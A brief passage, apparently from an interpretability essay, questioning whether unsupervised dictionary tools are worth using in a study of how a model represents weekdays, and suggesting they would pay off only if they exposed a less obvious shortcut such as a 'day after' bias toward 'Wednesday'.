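Lindsey and colleagues argue for starting with unsupervised tools because the mechanisms inside models are often hard to guess. That reason is weaker in the weekday study, where most people could guess that the model represents Tuesday and Wednesday. The dictionaries would be worth the effort if they revealed something less obvious, such as a shortcut from the phrase "day after" that favours "Wednesday" whatever day is in the prompt.
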